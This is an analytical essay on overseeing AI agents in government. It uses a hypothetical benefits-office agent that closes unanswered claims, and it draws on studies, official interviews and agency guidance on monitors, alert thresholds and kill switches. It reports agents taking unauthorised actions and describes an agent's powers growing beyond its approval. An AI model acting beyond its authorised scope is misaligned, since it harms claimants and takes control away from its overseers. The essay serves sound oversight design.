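| Caseworkers | The closed files, because only complete claims reach them |
| Team managers | Closures, which no longer belong to any team |
| Risk and audit staff | What the agent has done since they approved it |
| Senior officials | The lost claims; refusals stay level and the backlog shrinks, which looks like good news |
| Tribunals and the ombudsman | Most of the people affected, who received no refusal to appeal against |

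Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a similar pattern in an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting is reasonable on its own, but over a week most of the people the agent turns away are students who want supervision. They argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing the overall pattern may come too late to prevent harm.

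If the benefits office's agent takes 15 steps per claim, it takes 60,000 steps a month. Spending a minute approving each one would take 1,000 hours, which is all the time the forty caseworkers have for deciding claims. A yearly audit would take much less time but might not find a fault until hundreds of people had lost their claims.

Baum and colleagues propose that people set the agent's conditions before it starts: its purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should respect and the situations in which it must hand over to a person. They then inspect what it did and revise the conditions. Their account is philosophical, and they don't test it on a working agent. For the benefits office, it might lead to these controls:

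| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up earnings records | Log every search; stop automatically if the person has no claim | One search does little harm, but thousands could seriously invade people's privacy |
| Ask a claimant for a document | Log every letter; stop automatically if the daily number doubles | Nobody can take back a letter once it has gone |
| Close a file | A caseworker phones the claimant, then approves | The claimant may lose money without knowing why |
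| Change a claimant's bank details | Give the agent no access | A mistake could send the rent money to a stranger |

An automatic stop limits further damage but can't always undo what has happened. The benefits office can reopen a file in a minute, for example, but this won't help a claimant who has already lost her home. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a standard for agents that calls for kill switches and ways to restore the last safe state. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that such tools may not work when an agent's actions are irreversible.

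### Interviews with six German officials

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public bodies are equipped to oversee agents. From a literature review, they identified five areas of work:

- dividing responsibility for an agent whose parts belong to several departments;
- keeping track of which agents are running and what they are doing;
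- testing the whole agent on its actual task before launch, with help from the staff who do that work;
- protecting the agent from manipulation and its data from theft;
- auditing all of this independently.

Six German officials were interviewed for about half an hour each, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipal agency. Oversight of digital projects was generally well established only where the law required it, and just one official mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority. Separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto projects. Project teams consulted these units when something changed, such as the type of data a system used. Officials did not generally treat oversight as a continuing task after approval.

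Relations between these units and project teams were often adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before showing them to the reviewers. Officials reported better results where oversight staff helped manage the project.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents would make three existing problems worse. The first is keeping oversight continuous, because agents produce far too many events for staff to refer each one to a separate unit. The second is combining knowledge of the subject with technical skill. In the benefits office, caseworkers know that claimants move house, while the technicians know how to read the agent's logs. The third is coordination between departments, because agents use databases and tools that belong to several of them. The researchers recommend central coordination, with the departments that use the agents doing much of the daily oversight.

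The interviews are better evidence about how these agencies check ordinary digital projects than about AI agents. The interviewer explained what an agent was and asked what would have to change, so the officials' answers were partly predictions. The officials had volunteered after taking a course that Schmitz coordinated, and most people on the course did not take part, often for security or privacy reasons. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes the study's evidence as "emerging and context-specific".

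The recommendation also depends on staff who may not have time to carry it out. The same officials said that staff outside digital units had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and that these staff saw supervising imperfect tools as a burden. If the benefits office made caseworkers responsible for the agent, it would also have to reduce their quotas.

### What governments monitor in practice

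The OECD's more recent *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, draws on interviews with practitioners in 11 countries, at 25 organisations that already work with agents. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, according to *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026). The organisations mostly used agents for structured tasks where people could check the results and mistakes were limited or reversible. Many made agents wait for human review or approval at set checkpoints. One government department uses an agent to sort incoming correspondence and work out which legal provisions apply.

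These interviews don't show how well the checkpoints work. The OECD approached 74 organisations and 25 agreed to take part, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (Park, 2026). Nineteen of the 25 were companies and only four were public bodies, one of which took part as a regulator. The paper reports the organisations' own views, without independent measurements. An organisation whose agent had caused serious trouble might well have declined to talk about it.

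Governments are already using AI agents. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, report that Ukraine's Diia.AI provides government services through a chat interface and that Estonia is deploying a digital assistant called Bürokratt. Britain's competition authority has used agentic AI to find drip pricing, where sellers add charges during a purchase, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. These accounts describe the agents' tasks in more detail than their monitoring.

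At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted to give AI agents minimal privileges and continuously monitor the department's networks and tools. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people in the loop.

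Monitoring networks and tools is mainly a security measure. In the benefits office, it could reveal that the agent had opened a database it had no reason to use, but it would miss letters going to old addresses because nothing would be wrong with the network.

Australia's guidance is broader. In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum to its AI standard that covers agents. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* lists what agencies should monitor, including agents' behaviour, use of tools, memory, costs and authorisations. The Digital Transformation Agency also tells agencies to have people check at key stages that outcomes remain safe and accurate. These checks could catch the lost claims if reviewers looked at closed files. But some agencies may not follow the guidance.

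A public body also has to know which agents it has. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of 36 member countries use AI somewhere in government, but that limited internal lists of these uses make it harder to govern. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Insights Integrated Agents* lists unauthorised agents as a main concern.

### Using software to watch agents

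If people can't follow 60,000 steps a month, another program could do so and alert them when something looks wrong. Suppose 100 of the steps are plainly wrong, such as sending a letter to the wrong person. The monitoring program catches 90 of them and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of the other steps. Staff receive about 690 alerts a month, which take 115 hours to investigate at ten minutes each, compared with 1,000 hours to approve every step. The program can also pause an action within seconds, before a letter goes out.

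This largely solves the problems of volume and speed, but it also creates work. About 87 per cent of the alerts are false, so staff may start dismissing them unread. If the office doubles the agent's work, the number of alerts also doubles unless the program improves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI can relieve government of burdensome procedure only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems.

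The program would also miss the 15 lost claims a week if it checked each step against the agent's instructions. It could find them by counting closures, but someone first has to think of doing this and then decide how many closures should trigger an alert. If closures vary only by chance around 30 a week normally and 45 with the fault, the choice has large effects:

| Alert if weekly closures exceed | False alarms | Average wait for an alert once the fault begins | Claims lost by then |
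|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | One or two a year | Just over a week | About 20 |
| 50 | Almost none | Five weeks | About 75 |
| 60 | Almost none | Nearly a year and a half | About 1,100 |

A threshold of 40 seems clearly best, but the office wouldn't know in advance how large a fault to expect. With hundreds of such counts, one or two false alarms a year from each would also add up to a heavy workload. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that senior officials approve the thresholds and agree beforehand which signs will automatically trigger stricter controls or suspend the system. He has not tested this framework. If officials don't decide on a threshold, the supplier's default may apply.

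The office also has to choose who receives the alert. A technician might see that the agent is following its instructions and dismiss the alert. A caseworker would probably guess that people had moved, but she may not have the power to stop the agent. A benefits manager who can suspend closures would be a better choice. If she doesn't respond within two days, the agent could automatically stop closing files. That would leave some abandoned claims open longer, which does little harm.

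When an alert fails, the threshold may have been too high, the manager may not have read it, or the program may have broken down. Different people could be responsible in each case. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's conditions must answer for what it does, even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. In a public body, though, one official may set the agent's goals and another the thresholds. Unless the office has recorded who is responsible for each, "the monitor raised no alert" could become an ethics sink. Staff and claimants still need ways to report incidents, because the program detects only what someone has set it to detect.

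### Whether narrow powers are enough

Limiting what the agent can do removes some of these difficulties. Managers can't watch junior officials all day either, so they use spending limits, second signatures, file checks and appeals. On this view, an agent that can only read records and draft letters needs no new system of oversight, because the official who acts on its work is already subject to these controls.

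*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* suggests that as the time to intervene shrinks, organisations may have to restrict an agent's actions in advance and make sure they can be undone. Schmitz and colleagues think agents for narrow tasks may be more practical for now, and that new departments within existing structures could test agents before launch and audit them occasionally. DIGIT reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice on limiting agents' autonomy and isolating them from other systems after several incidents in which AI took unauthorised actions.

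In the benefits office, narrow powers would work well for closing files. The agent could give caseworkers a weekly list of the 45 people who had not replied. At ten minutes each, the calls would take seven and a half hours, or about 11 minutes for each of the forty caseworkers. Caseworkers would reach most of the people who had moved, and nobody would have to choose an alert threshold to protect those claims.

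Requiring approval would work less well for the 1,000 letters a month, because caseworkers who had to approve them all would probably start doing so at a glance. If the agent sent the letters without approval, somebody would need to watch for patterns such as an unusual number of unanswered letters.

An agent's powers can also grow after approval. A manager who is short of staff has good reason to let it close files, even if its approval did not cover that. If she sees this as a small change of settings, she may not consult the people who approved the agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls for research into when a single certification is enough, who can withdraw approval, and how oversight duties should change when someone updates an agent or connects it to new tools. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* already tells departments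 considering agents to check whether the government's approval rules for automated decisions apply.

The benefits office could list the agent's powers in its approval and make that approval lapse whenever someone adds a new one. It should keep counting closures even if the agent never regains the power to close files, because caseworkers would lose the same 15 claims a week if they got too busy to phone people.
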